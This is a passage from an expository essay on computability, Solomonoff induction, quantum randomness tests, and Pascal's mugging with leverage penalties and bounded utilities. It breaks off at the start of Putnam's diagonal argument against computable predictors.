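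The theory idealises the material as an infinite lattice. A program can calculate the energy levels of any finite sample, because they come from a finite matrix. Cubitt and colleagues note that as the samples get larger, such a material can look gapless until a gap of 1 suddenly appears at some threshold size. No program can calculate this threshold for every $n$. An experimenter who has seen no gap so far cannot rule out a gap at the next size from those measurements alone, but a program could have predicted the result for each sample.

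*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) studies a definition of the spectral gap for an infinite material with no edges. A program can compute upper bounds that converge on this gap, but no general program can compute lower bounds that converge on it. So if the gap is below 0.1, a program will eventually prove it, but no program can confirm every nonzero gap.

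Undecidability can also depend on very exact forces. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) prove that an arbitrarily small change makes the question decidable for a related one-dimensional construction, in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*. There, marker particles divide a chain into segments, and two energies cancel exactly, leaving a bonus of at most $2^{-2^w}$ for a segment of $w$ particles. For ten particles, this is about $10^{-308}$. Adding even a tiny energy penalty to each marker outweighs the bonus for all long segments, so a program only has to check chains up to a fixed length. It is not known whether the two-dimensional materials have a similar weakness, although Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that such a simple change would be enough.

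### Undecidability and a theory of everything

Geroch and Hartle proposed quantum gravity as a candidate for uncomputable physics. One approach averages over all possible shapes of four-dimensional spacetime, approximating each with a finite set of connected points. To avoid counting a shape twice, a computer would have to recognise when two of these structures are topologically the same, and no program can do this in every case. Geroch and Hartle left open whether the averages are computable, because there might be another way to calculate them, or the correct theory might count the duplicates.

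Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw the much stronger conclusion that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They treat a theory of quantum gravity as a finite set of axioms from which a computer derives consequences. If the axioms are consistent and can express arithmetic, then by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements cannot be proved from them. Faizal and colleagues take some of these statements to be physical facts, such as the detailed states of black holes, and cite the spectral gap as a supporting example. They propose adding a "truth predicate" that no algorithm can reproduce, and give this as their reason for ruling out a simulation.

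Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that a computer can run rules without anyone proving everything about them. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid switches on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether the pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can always work out the next step. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, one would need a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

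In *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument...”*, a response to a different commentator, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) say that their claim is about nature, not human minds. They hold that nature makes unprovable truths real just as it makes solutions of Einstein's equations real. They argue that either a complete theory must include such truths or reality is inconsistent. But this leaves out the possibility Redden describes, that the world is consistent and follows computable rules, yet some truths about its endless future have no proof. The spectral gap fits that possibility well, since a computer can simulate every finite sample. Redden's reply seems to defeat this argument that physics isn't computable, though it doesn't show that physics is computable.

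### What a finite record can show

Suppose an experiment did measure $K$. Each reading would have finitely many digits, and there would be finitely many readings, so the whole record would be finite and some program would print it. A finite record therefore cannot refute the physical Church-Turing thesis. For $K$, the program that prints the record can be short. All the programs after the twelfth together add less than a millionth to $K$, so a computable law that stores twelve yes-or-no answers fits a reading accurate to one part in a million. An accuracy of one part in ten trillion takes 27 answers.

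The argument shows only that for every record there is some program that fits it, and different records may need different programs. A program that just stores past readings takes about as many bits to write down as the readings and does not predict the next one.

A learner can predict new readings only if it can find a pattern before they arrive. The ideal Solomonoff predictor does well on $K$ because the digits are answers to halting questions, which it can learn with few errors. It would do no better than guessing on Chaitin's constant, although the same argument about finite records applies to both numbers.

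Identifying the law is even harder. A learner with only computable hypotheses will never settle on "the reading is $K$", and no program can reliably confirm a theory that predicts the whole list of halting answers. But a result by Kelly and Schulte implies that a program can settle permanently on "false" if and only if such a theory is false. One method is to run all the programs in parallel and track the first recorded answer that disagrees with what has happened so far. The verdict is "false" while that answer's place in the list stays the same and "true" whenever it changes. If the theory is true, each disagreement comes from a program that hasn't halted yet but eventually will, so the verdict keeps returning to "true". If the theory is false, the first real error eventually becomes the first disagreement permanently, so the verdict stays "false".

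### Testing a law without deriving its predictions

Kelly and Schulte show that a computer can sometimes test a theory whose predictions no program can calculate. Take the theory "if program $n$ halts, light $n$ comes on", which makes no claim about the other lights. No program can decide for every light whether the theory makes a prediction about it. But a computer can run all the programs and check each light when its program halts, and if the theory is false, it will eventually find a light that is off when it should be on. When each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, a program can at least list, one by one, the predictions of any theory that a computer is sure to refute if the theory is false.

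Kelly and Schulte's more extreme theory requires observations with infinitely many possible values. It determines every reading, but no program can even list its predictions. Each reading contains an answer and a number that helps a computer check that answer against other readings, including later ones. The computer may therefore detect an error only long after it occurred.

A Bayesian learner cannot wait like this, because Bayes' rule requires it to give the theory probability zero as soon as the data contradict it. Suppose that a program could calculate the learner's probabilities, and that these always converged to 1 if the theory was true and to 0 if it was false. A program could then find the theory's fiftieth prediction, for example, by searching through possible records of fifty or more readings for one that leaves the theory with a positive probability. That record must agree with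 the theory, so its fiftieth reading is the prediction. But no program can calculate the theory's predictions, so no such learner exists.

Kelly and Schulte prove this even for many learners that no computer could run. Adding an uncomputable theory to a learner's hypothesis class may therefore not be enough, because the learner also has to work out when the data have refuted the theory. Kelly and Schulte note, however, that every Bayesian learner gives probability 1 to its own eventual success, and they leave open whether requiring success on every possible sequence of data is too strict.

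### What a short uncomputable law offers

A physicist who believes that the reading is $K$ can state the law in one line and never has to change it, but to predict the reading more accurately, they have to settle whether a few more programs halt. Geroch and Hartle imagine physicists predicting a result to within 10%, then working much harder to reach 1%, and needing further new ideas to reach 0.1%. They call this "merely an inconvenience". Hartle (2018), in *Essays*, still thought that uncomputable predictions would change little in physics, although it would become important to ask whether there are algorithms for approximating them.

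A list of twelve stored answers does not help predict the thirteenth. A physicist who has the short law knows which mathematical question to work on next, so a proof that program 13 never halts becomes a prediction about the experiment. If the law also covers other experiments, the same proof applies to them. A physicist who accepts the law is also committed to a definite result at every level of accuracy, including those nobody has reached, whereas someone who keeps adding answers to a list can accommodate any reading.

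A computable learner can get much of this benefit if its class includes a program that runs the listed programs, searches for proofs that others never halt, and predicts readings accordingly. Where neither method has given an answer yet, the physicist is uncertain too. The physicist's law is a better explanation, but it doesn't by itself lead to better predictions.

One could also admit some uncomputable laws to the hypothesis class. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether the Solomonoff prior would be good enough in practice even if it led to incorrect beliefs. A commenter on it quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that event probabilities should at least be computable in the limit, meaning that some program's output converges on them. The number $K$ is also computable in the limit. A program can run more and more of the listed programs for longer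 and longer, adding $3^{-n}$ whenever program $n$ halts, and its running total will converge to $K$. But the program cannot in general report how close its total is to $K$, so a learner that admitted this law still could not determine how accurate the latest total was.

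## Random bits and an agent that believes only in fixed laws

For many measurements, quantum theory gives only probabilities. A single photon that meets a half-silvered mirror is equally likely to reach either of two detectors, and on the standard interpretation nothing determines beforehand which one. Engineers build random number generators with this setup, recording 0 for one detector and 1 for the other.

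Suppose an agent considers only deterministic laws, each of which gives probability 1 to one infinite sequence of bits and 0 to every other. How the agent handles the quantum bits depends on which laws it considers.

### A short list of laws

If the agent starts with 1,000 laws, each quantum bit contradicts, on average, half of those that remain. About one is left after ten bits, and the probability that any is left after twenty is below 1 in 1,000. The agent can keep predicting as long as any law remains, but when only one does, it is certain of the next bit and has an even chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, its log loss is infinite and all its weights are zero, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, says that a predictor in this position would "go into a coma".

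One extra hypothesis would prevent the breakdown. If the agent gave any positive weight to the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips, that hypothesis would have all the weight once the bits had contradicted every fixed law.

### Laws that store the past

The agent can also always have a law that fits the bits seen so far without any hypothesis of chance, if its list is infinite and includes enough odd laws. One such list contains every law of the form "print these $k$ bits, then print zeros forever". For each $k$, a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$ can be split equally among the $2^k$ laws, so that the weights of the whole list add up to 1.

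Whatever the first $n$ bits turn out to be, some laws have stored exactly those bits, and between them these laws go on in every possible way. Those with more than $n$ stored bits split evenly over the next one. Only the laws that have just run out of stored bits all predict a zero. If the $n$th bit was a 1, the agent's probability that the next bit is 0 is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

After 1,000 bits this is 0.5005. If the last ten bits had been zeros, it would be about 0.84, because the endless zeros might have begun. But whatever the bits are, the agent's total log loss on the first $n$ is at most $n + \log_2 n$. That bound is about 1,010 bits for the first thousand and 1,000,020 for the first million. Someone who knows that the bits are fair coin tosses would have a log loss of 1,000 and 1,000,000.

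This agent is certain that every bit will be zero from some point on. It will almost surely be wrong about that forever, but it predicts nearly as well as an agent that believes the bits are random.

The agent's extra loss keeps growing, and no weights on a list of fixed sequences could bound it. A learner that never fell more than $c$ bits behind the fair coin must give every set of sequences at least $2^{-c}$ times the coin's probability. But the agent gives probability 0 to the set of all sequences not on its list, which has probability 1 under the coin.

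### Coin flips on the input tape

The Solomonoff prior avoids even this slow growth, although its definition mentions only programs and each program's output is fixed. It does so because the programs in its sum need not be complete. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines them as the bits that the machine has read by the time it prints the last bit of the data, and any bits can follow them in the input.

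A program can begin with an instruction to copy the rest of its input to the output. If this instruction takes 100 bits, then for any $n$ bits of data there is a program of $100+n$ bits that prints them. The predictor's total loss on $n$ quantum bits is therefore at most $n+100$.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, apply the same idea to every program. On a universal machine, a program begins with a header that selects some simpler machine, and the remaining bits are that machine's input. A program with a header of $a$ bits and $b$ bits of input contributes $2^{-(a+b)} = 2^{-a}\times 2^{-b}$. Grouping the programs by header gives

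$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(h_i)}\,\lambda_i(x)$$

where $h_i$ is the header for machine $i$, and $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that this machine's output begins with $x$ when its input is coin flips. For the copying machine, $\lambda_i$ is the fair coin. A machine that reads two bits at a time, and prints tails only if both are 0, turns the same input into a coin that lands heads three times in four. The sum over deterministic programs is therefore also a weighted mixture of probabilistic hypotheses.

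Such a learner doesn't overfit, even though every program that survives reproduces the past exactly, noise included. The three-quarters coin shows why. Suppose 1,000 tosses contain 750 heads. The copying machine prints this record from only one input, which is 1,000 bits long and contributes $2^{-1000}$. The two-bit machine needs 2,000 bits, but three different pairs of bits print a head, so $3^{750}$ inputs print the record. Together they contribute about $2^{-811}$. Even if the two-bit machine's header is 100 bits longer, its inputs still contribute about $2^{89}$ times as much as the copying machine's.

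The conversion also works in the other direction. Given any mixture over the hypotheses that such machines can produce, with weights that some program can approximate from below, Wood and colleagues build a universal machine whose output, when fed coin flips, has exactly the same probabilities. If a hypothesis has weight 3/8, it can have one header of two bits and another of three, since $1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$. Earlier work had shown that the two constructions agree up to constant factors, and this proof shows that they give exactly the same family of priors.

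The input can also come from a source other than a fair coin. Sterkenburg (2015) proves in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* that any computable random source gives the same family of priors, with a suitable choice of universal machines, as long as no single endless sequence has positive probability under it. A biased coin meets this condition, but a two-headed coin doesn't, because it produces the all-heads sequence with certainty. Sterkenburg later calls these results a *representation theorem* because they describe the same priors in very different ways.

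An agent with this prior makes the same predictions whether we describe it as unsure which fixed sequence is on the input tape or as giving some weight to a fair coin. So it seems a mistake to ask whether the agent believes in chance, if the question is about its predictions. The descriptions do differ in what gets positive weight. Only the second gives the agent a hypothesis class containing the truth, because the fair coin has positive weight while each complete tape has probability zero.

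### Uncomputable records and uncomputable laws

A fair coin has a computable law, but the endless record of its tosses is uncomputable with probability 1. Any particular endless sequence has probability zero, and since programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, all the computable sequences together have probability zero as well. The Solomonoff class still includes the coin, because it leaves out only uncomputable laws, such as one that fixes the digits of Chaitin's constant as the outcomes, or one that makes this constant the probability of heads. (A world that fixes no probabilities at all is a separate case.)

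In quantum theory, the state of a system and the choice of measurement determine the probabilities. If a program can calculate both to any accuracy, it can calculate the probabilities too. So an endless run of quantum bits may well be uncomputable without being a problem for a learner that has only computable laws.

An uncomputable record need not be hard to predict. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, give the example of a random sequence with a 0 inserted after every bit, which is still uncomputable even though half of its bits are obvious. The ideal predictor loses about 500,000 bits on a million terms of this sequence, compared with about a million bits on a million fair tosses. It loses far fewer on the halting answers, which are also uncomputable.

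Some physicists make the stronger claim that an ideal generator of quantum bits built on the Kochen-Specker theorem would produce an uncomputable sequence with certainty, not just with probability 1 (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018, *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*). The theorem says that, for quantum systems with at least three levels, the results of all possible measurements cannot be fixed in advance unless a result may depend on which compatible measurements are made with it. The claim also requires a physical assumption, roughly that if a program could compute a result in advance, the result was already a definite property of the system. Finite data would not show the difference between certainty and probability 1. Calude and colleagues accept that such a device could print a billion zeros, as long as it did not print zeros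 forever.

### Looking for uncomputability in the bits

Several groups have looked for traces of uncomputability in real quantum bits. Calude and colleagues took ten strings of $2^{32}$ bits, about 4.3 billion, from each of five sources: two quantum devices, two software generators and the digits of $\pi$. Three of their five tests distinguished the quantum sources from the software ones. The clearest result came from counting how often each short block of bits occurred. The counts were 3.5 to 8 times as uneven for the quantum devices as for the other sources.

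This looks more like a sign of imperfect hardware than of the uncomputability that Calude and colleagues inferred from it. An ideal coin would have produced counts about as even as those from good software, and a slightly biased coin is no more uncomputable than a fair one. Their test most closely tied to incompressibility found no difference.

That test uses a method for recognising prime numbers. The method checks a number $n$ by doing a short calculation with each of several random numbers below $n$. If $n$ is composite, at least half of the possible picks show that it is, and if $n$ is prime, none does. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that picks drawn in a certain way from a long enough incompressible string always give the right answer. Truly random bits might therefore work slightly better here than bits from a short program.

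Abbott and colleagues developed four versions of the test and ran them on 80 strings of $2^{26}$ bits (about 67 million) from each of six sources. One source was a superconducting quantum device based on the Kochen-Specker theorem. Three versions used the 246,683 composite numbers of up to 16 digits that most resemble primes.

- Two versions found no significant difference between the quantum device and the rest.
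- In another, the quantum bits did better than most of the other sources. But when the researchers swapped all the 0s and 1s, the quantum bits did worse by a similar amount. Swapping cannot change whether a sequence is computable, so the likely cause was the device's slight bias towards zeros.
- The last version, which could handle only composite numbers below 50, found a difference from three of the software generators that vanished after the swap. Abbott and colleagues could not explain it and called the result ambiguous.

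Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, repeated the four tests with 100 strings of about 1.68 billion bits from each of two quantum and four software generators. They found no difference that pointed to uncomputability. One of the quantum devices was slow and had produced only 6.4 million bits, so they cut these into pieces of 64,000 bits and repeated each piece more than 26,000 times. Two of the four tests did not distinguish the resulting strings from the others, even though the repetition made them extremely compressible. A null result from such tests is therefore weak evidence about whether the quantum bits are special.

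The ideal Solomonoff predictor could easily tell many such sources apart. Its total loss on a software generator's output stops growing at about the combined length of the program and its seed, perhaps a few thousand bits, while its loss on fair quantum bits grows by about one bit for each bit observed. But no program can calculate that loss. A researcher can prove that a string is compressible by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was not thorough enough. Abbott and colleagues imagine a box that prints the binary digits of $\pi$ from the ten-billionth onwards. Its output would pass the standard statistical tests although it is entirely fixed. Even a proof that a string has no short description would not show that its source is uncomputable, because for every finite string there is a program that prints it.

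Finite tests are still useful for finding bias, correlations and badly designed software. In *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs*, Mongia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that, in some settings, predicted the next 8-bit number from a simple software generator about 95% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. But generators usually scramble their raw bits to remove bias, and the study supports an earlier theorem that after scrambling, a user cannot tell from the bits whether the source was quantum.

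Better evidence comes from examining the device. In *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and Stoica (2026) propose adding a second optical circuit that reverses each step of the generator. If photons come out in the same state they went in, the generator is probably performing the operation the theory requires, although the check misses manufacturing errors that both circuits share. The case for chance then depends mostly on quantum theory and the theorem's assumptions, and only slightly on the output bits.

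### What a fixed law would have to be like

Someone who thinks every event has a fixed cause can still hold that a deterministic law produces the quantum bits. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, show that for pairs of entangled particles, such a law must be uncomputable if the particles can't be used to send signals.

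Alice and Bob are far apart, and each has a box. In every round, they each enter a bit and receive one. If the boxes contain entangled particles, the outputs are correlated in a way that a deterministic model can reproduce only if at least one box's output sometimes depends on the bit the other person entered. According to quantum theory, Alice and Bob cannot use this dependence to send messages.

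If a program determined the outputs, Alice and Bob could use it to send messages. Suppose Bob's output depends on Alice's input, and they know an upper limit on the program's running time. In some rounds, both enter bits they agreed on beforehand. Bob searches a list of all programs that run within the limit and picks the first that fits his box's outputs so far. After finitely many mistakes, he has one that predicts his box correctly. In the other rounds, Alice enters her message, and Bob chooses his input so that his output reveals hers whenever the program makes this possible. They switch between learning and messaging on a computable schedule that is too complex for the boxes to predict within the time limit.

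Bob never knows that he has finished learning, but he does finish in a finite time, so if he and Alice are far enough apart, the message arrives before light could. If such messages are impossible, either no program determines the outputs or the program runs longer than any time limit Alice and Bob try. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, is consistent with this result because its particles start from random positions that nobody can know exactly.

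An agent with only fixed, computable laws therefore has no law that matches these correlations forever and also rules out faster-than-light messages. It can still predict the boxes well by shifting its weight to laws that have more and more of the results built in. A physicist who believes in an uncomputable fixed law has a hypothesis that could be true, but without a way to work out the law's next output, they would bet on each bit as if it were random.

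## A claim so improbable that no evidence can establish it

A hypothesis can have a positive prior probability so small that a learner could never collect enough evidence to establish it. Most tiny priors can be overcome, however. Xu gives the example of someone who says that their name is Mark Xu. Before they speak, the odds of that name are at best one in a million. Afterwards, the listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that the person's driving licence says the same. Hearing the name has multiplied the odds by 20 million, which is about 24 bits of evidence.

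### How far n bits can move the odds

Suppose a learner compares a hypothesis $H$ with a rival $R$ after observing a record $x$ of $n$ bits. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a ratio of two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(H\mid x)}{P(R\mid x)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(x\mid H)}{P(x\mid R)} \;\le\; \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times 2^{n}$$

The inequality holds if the rival assigns every $n$-bit record a probability of at least $2^{-n}$, as the hypothesis of fair coin flips does. The numerator of the last fraction is at most 1, so $n$ bits of evidence multiply the odds by at most $2^n$. If the odds start at $2^{-1000}$, reaching even odds takes at least 1,000 bits, and exactly 1,000 are enough only if $H$ predicted every bit with certainty.

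The rival hypothesis doesn't have to be plausible. The Solomonoff prior always includes at least one rival, the program that copies coin flips to its output. If that program has a weight of $2^{-100}$ and $H$ has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the odds of $H$ against it start at $2^{-900}$, and the learner needs at least 900 bits of data to make them even.

Yudkowsky (2013) estimates in *Pascal's Muggle* that a human brain receives roughly a million bits of visual information per second, so a thousand bits arrive in about a thousandth of a second. A century of seeing provides about $3\times10^{15}$ bits. For a human, prior odds far below 1 in $2^{3\times10^{15}}$ therefore have the same effect on belief as a prior of exactly zero. The regret bound from the start still applies, since $\log_2(1/w)$ is finite, but it allows a loss larger than anyone could incur in a lifetime.

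Nobody would choose such a prior for an ordinary hypothesis. The reason for considering one comes from decision theory.

### The mugger's number

In *Pascal’s Mugging*, a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people. In a later version, the stranger offers to save $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people, also written 3^^^3, which is smaller but still large enough to cause the same problem.

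The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, two arrows mean repeated powers, and three arrows mean repeating the two-arrow operation:

$$3\uparrow3 = 3^3 = 27$$

$$3\uparrow\uparrow3 = 3^{3^3} = 7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$$

$$3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3 = 3\uparrow\uparrow7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$$

The last number, $N$, is a tower of powers containing about 7.6 trillion threes. A tower of only four threes has 3.6 trillion digits. For a tower of five, the number of digits is itself 3.6 trillion digits long.

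A short program can calculate $N$, given enough time and memory, so a prior that penalises only complexity hardly penalises the size of the stranger's claim. Suppose the whole story, including the magic powers, takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its prior is then about $10^{-301}$, and $10^{-301}$ times $N$ is still enormous. An agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved will therefore hand over the money.

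Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth a bet on God. The mugger's argument does not need an infinite reward. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue between Pascal and the mugger, the mugger insists that "my powers are strictly finite".

One traditional answer to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a similar "many muggers" response. Yudkowsky had argued that such possibilities would have to cancel almost exactly. If a stranger's promise to save $N$ people makes it even slightly more likely that they will be saved than killed, that difference times $N$ outweighs everything else.

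A worse problem than paying the mugger five dollars is that the agent's expected utility never converges as it adds up longer and longer hypotheses. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, but a few extra bits can increase $N$ by a far larger factor. The agent's predictions still converge, because no hypothesis can assign an observation a probability above 1. The same prior can therefore make an agent an excellent predictor and leave it unable to compare two actions. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* treats this as the deeper problem, because paying a mugger is at least something an agent can do.

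### A penalty for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested the *leverage penalty*, which is based on how rarely anyone has power over many others. If one person controls the fate of $X$ people, someone picked at random from that world has only about a 1 in $X$ chance of being that person. The prior probability of having such power should therefore be inversely proportional to the number of people affected.

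The penalty cancels the mugger's number. At a probability of $1/N$, an offer to save $N$ people is worth one life on average, and naming a larger number gains the mugger nothing. One life for five dollars would still be a bargain, and the agent might haggle the price down to a penny. *Pascal’s Muggle* therefore keeps the complexity penalty as well. A hypothesis that takes $K$ bits to describe then contributes at most about

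$$2^{-K}\times\frac{1}{X}\times X = 2^{-K}$$

lives to the expected total, and with a suitable code these contributions add up to no more than 1.

Yudkowsky objects that an agent with this prior cannot respond properly to evidence. In his story, the stranger offers to save a googolplex of people, $10^{10^{100}}$, and the agent refuses. The stranger's clothes then turn into robes full of tiny galaxies and the sky tears open, but the agent still refuses, explaining that even rearranging the planets would not be enough evidence. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books.

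The table shows the least evidence an agent would need to reach even odds if its prior odds were 1 in $X$ and its rival hypothesis were coin flips.

| People affected ($X$) | Bits needed | Time at a million bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 20 | 20 millionths of a second |
| $10^{80}$ | 266 | 0.27 thousandths of a second |
| $10^{10^{12}}$ | 3.3 trillion | 38 days |
| A googolplex | $3.3\times10^{100}$ | $10^{87}$ years |
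| $N$ | about 1.6 times a tower one three shorter than $N$ | beyond any useful comparison |

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. If an agent could store one bit of evidence in each, that evidence would raise the odds by a factor of at most $2^{10^{80}}$, which is less than a tower of five threes.

Real evidence would support the stranger's claim even less than the table allows, because coin flips are not the only rival explanation. The torn sky is just as likely if the stranger has enormous powers but is lying about the googolplex. The agent can come to believe in the powers quite quickly, but it can't accept that its five dollars will save so many people.

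The penalty does not stop people from believing that they live in the universe astronomers describe. Yudkowsky supposes that our descendants could have about $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and that the 100 billion humans so far are responsible for whether they do. He estimates the prior probability of being in that position at about $10^{-68}$, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room provides far more than that, as long as few other beings have the same experience.

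### The physicist who rejects the equations

In the second half of Yudkowsky's story, which involves no magic, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. Her colleague, who uses the leverage prior, works out that if the equations are true, future people could use dark energy for computing, and a googolplex of people could exist. Whether they ever exist depends partly on whether humanity survives the present. The equations therefore imply that people alive now can affect a googolplex of others, so the colleague rejects them, however much telescope data supports them.

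A petabyte is $8\times10^{15}$ bits, so even a million petabytes would fall short of what the colleague needs by a factor of about $10^{78}$. The equations might take only 500 bits to write down, but the population they imply is enough on its own to make them unbelievable.

The colleague's predictions may be only slightly worse. The same class of hypotheses contains laws that agree with the equations in every experiment so far but fail before anyone can build the vast computer. If specifying such a failure takes another 100 bits, and the penalty for the smaller future that remains adds 226, the regret bound limits the extra loss to about 826 bits for as long as that law and the equations agree. Most of that loss would come early, and nobody would notice it in petabytes of data. But the colleague would expect the computer to fail, and so, long before any observation exposed the mistake, would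 see no point in designing it or protecting the future it makes possible.

### Keeping the law and doubting the leverage

Hanson's argument is about a person's position, so perhaps the penalty should not apply to the equations. The colleague could accept the equations and doubt only that anything people do now has such large effects. The physicist in the story suggests that her actions might be so evenly balanced that they make no difference to humanity's survival. The balance would have to be almost perfect, because only about 100 billion people have ever lived, and the colleague estimates that each has at least a ten-trillionth of the total influence on the future. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion only lowers the exponent from $10^{100}$ to $10^{100}-13$.

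The colleague could instead doubt being on the early Earth at all. If a googolplex of people will exist, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of hallucinating the colleague's exact $n$-bit record, then the expected number who hallucinate it is a googolplex divided by $2^n$. For a lifetime's record this is still enormous, while only one person has the record for the right reasons. This is the same limit on $n$ bits, expressed as a number of people. The doubt also seems to undermine the reply, because someone who thinks their memories of the telescope data are a hallucination no longer has a reason to believe the equations.

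Whether the law escapes the penalty also depends on how a person should reason about being one of many. One law might allow 100 billion people, and an equally simple law might allow those same people followed by a googolplex more. A learner who reasons as if drawn at random from the people in whichever world is real (the *self-sampling assumption*) would think it had almost no chance of being among the first 100 billion if the second law were true. Finding that it is among them is such strong evidence against the second law that the learner rejects it, as the colleague did. Under the *self-indication assumption*, the learner first weights each world by its number of people, which exactly cancels this evidence.

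But *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* points out that this weighting gives no well-defined probabilities when the expected number of people is infinite. It also argues that expected utilities do not converge even with the leverage penalty. If we consider a world of honest muggers and an equally large world full of frauds, refusing looks best. If we then include a still larger world with more honest muggers, paying looks best, and the best choice keeps switching as we include larger worlds. The penalty works if each world has a fixed total weight to divide among its inhabitants. Yudkowsky suggests a multiverse that would work this way, though he says he is confused about what the weight would be.

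A penalty based on the number of people affected also has a gap. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* notes that the mugger could threaten to make a single person suffer $N$ times as intensely. There would then be no group of $N$ people from which to pick someone at random, so a penalty meant to cover this case would have to depend on utility directly.

### Bounding the utilities

An agent whose utility has an upper limit needs no leverage penalty. Suppose it values saving $n$ lives at $n/(n+10^{12})$, which is always below 1, and values five dollars at a thousandth of a life. It will pay the mugger only if the probability of success exceeds about $10^{-15}$, whatever number the mugger names. Its prior can depend on complexity alone, so it can believe the dark energy equations as soon as the data support them.

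The drawback is that, when choosing between large benefits, this agent prefers saving $10^{15}$ lives for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number, even $N$. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such theories timid because they permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. They prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is timid, reckless, or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks a minute chance of something vastly better above any sure thing. In a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

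For an AI that has to learn physics, bounding the utilities seems the better fix. It changes how much the agent values a vast future but still lets it learn that one is possible. Someone who thinks that twice as many lives are always twice as good will see this as a serious drawback.

### Accepting the disbelief

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, and would give infinite stakes a probability of exactly zero. The obvious objection is that this is motivated reasoning, because it rejects a claim about the world for having awkward consequences for decisions. The essay replies that Occam's razor has no better foundation. People prefer simple laws because they could learn nothing otherwise, and a prior against enormous stakes might be justified in the same way.

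A commenter objects that usefulness would equally justify preferring simple laws with one arbitrary exception. Occam's razor also lets a learner accept a complicated law after a manageable amount of data, while the leverage penalty can permanently prevent it from accepting a simple one.

The essay also discusses a defence by Holden Karnofsky that relies on experience. If past actions suggest that the values of actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a claim that an action is worth more than 40 has a probability below $10^{-349}$. This is far harsher than a leverage penalty, and the essay raises the concern that it would make people too sceptical of rare events.

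An agent can keep disbelieving the stranger and still pay. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if not. The agent's probability that the stranger is honest rises from $1/N$ to $10^9/N$, and with $N$ lives at stake, paying five dollars saves an expected billion lives. The agent therefore pays, though it remains practically certain that the stranger is lying. If the prior were exactly zero, the expected number of lives saved would be zero whatever the evidence. So for an agent with unlimited utilities, a nonzero prior too small to affect its beliefs can still determine what it does. Yudkowsky finds paying while disbelieving less stupid than ignoring the torn sky, but suspiciously clever.

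He says he would treat the torn sky as a sign that his prior was wrong, and would stop applying Bayes' rule to it. This is incoherent as it stands, as the mugger in his dialogue points out. The claim's probability now must be at least the probability that the sky will tear, times the claim's probability if it does. If those are one in a billion and one in a thousand, the claim already has a probability of at least $10^{-12}$, and the agent should pay before the sky tears.

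Yudkowsky accepts the incoherence and attributes it to limited computing power. He compares it to giving a theorem even odds until someone points out a lemma that makes it obvious. The comparison seems weak, because thinking of the lemma is enough to change the estimate, whereas the agent has already thought about the torn sky. A rule like this could still let an agent recover from a badly chosen prior, which Bayes' rule alone cannot do. Yudkowsky admits he has not fully specified when the agent should apply it.

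## A sequence built to defeat the predictor

An agent with a leverage penalty could switch to a better prior, but some gaps recur whatever prior a learner starts with. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that any learner whose predictions a program can calculate will fail to learn some sequence that a program can print. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction.

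### Always the less likely bit

The proof builds an infinite sequence of bits from a program that reads any finite string of bits and gives a probability that the next bit is 1. The first bit is 1 if the program, run on the empty string, gives 1 a probability of at most one half, and 0 otherwise. The same rule gives each later bit, with the program run on all the bits so far.

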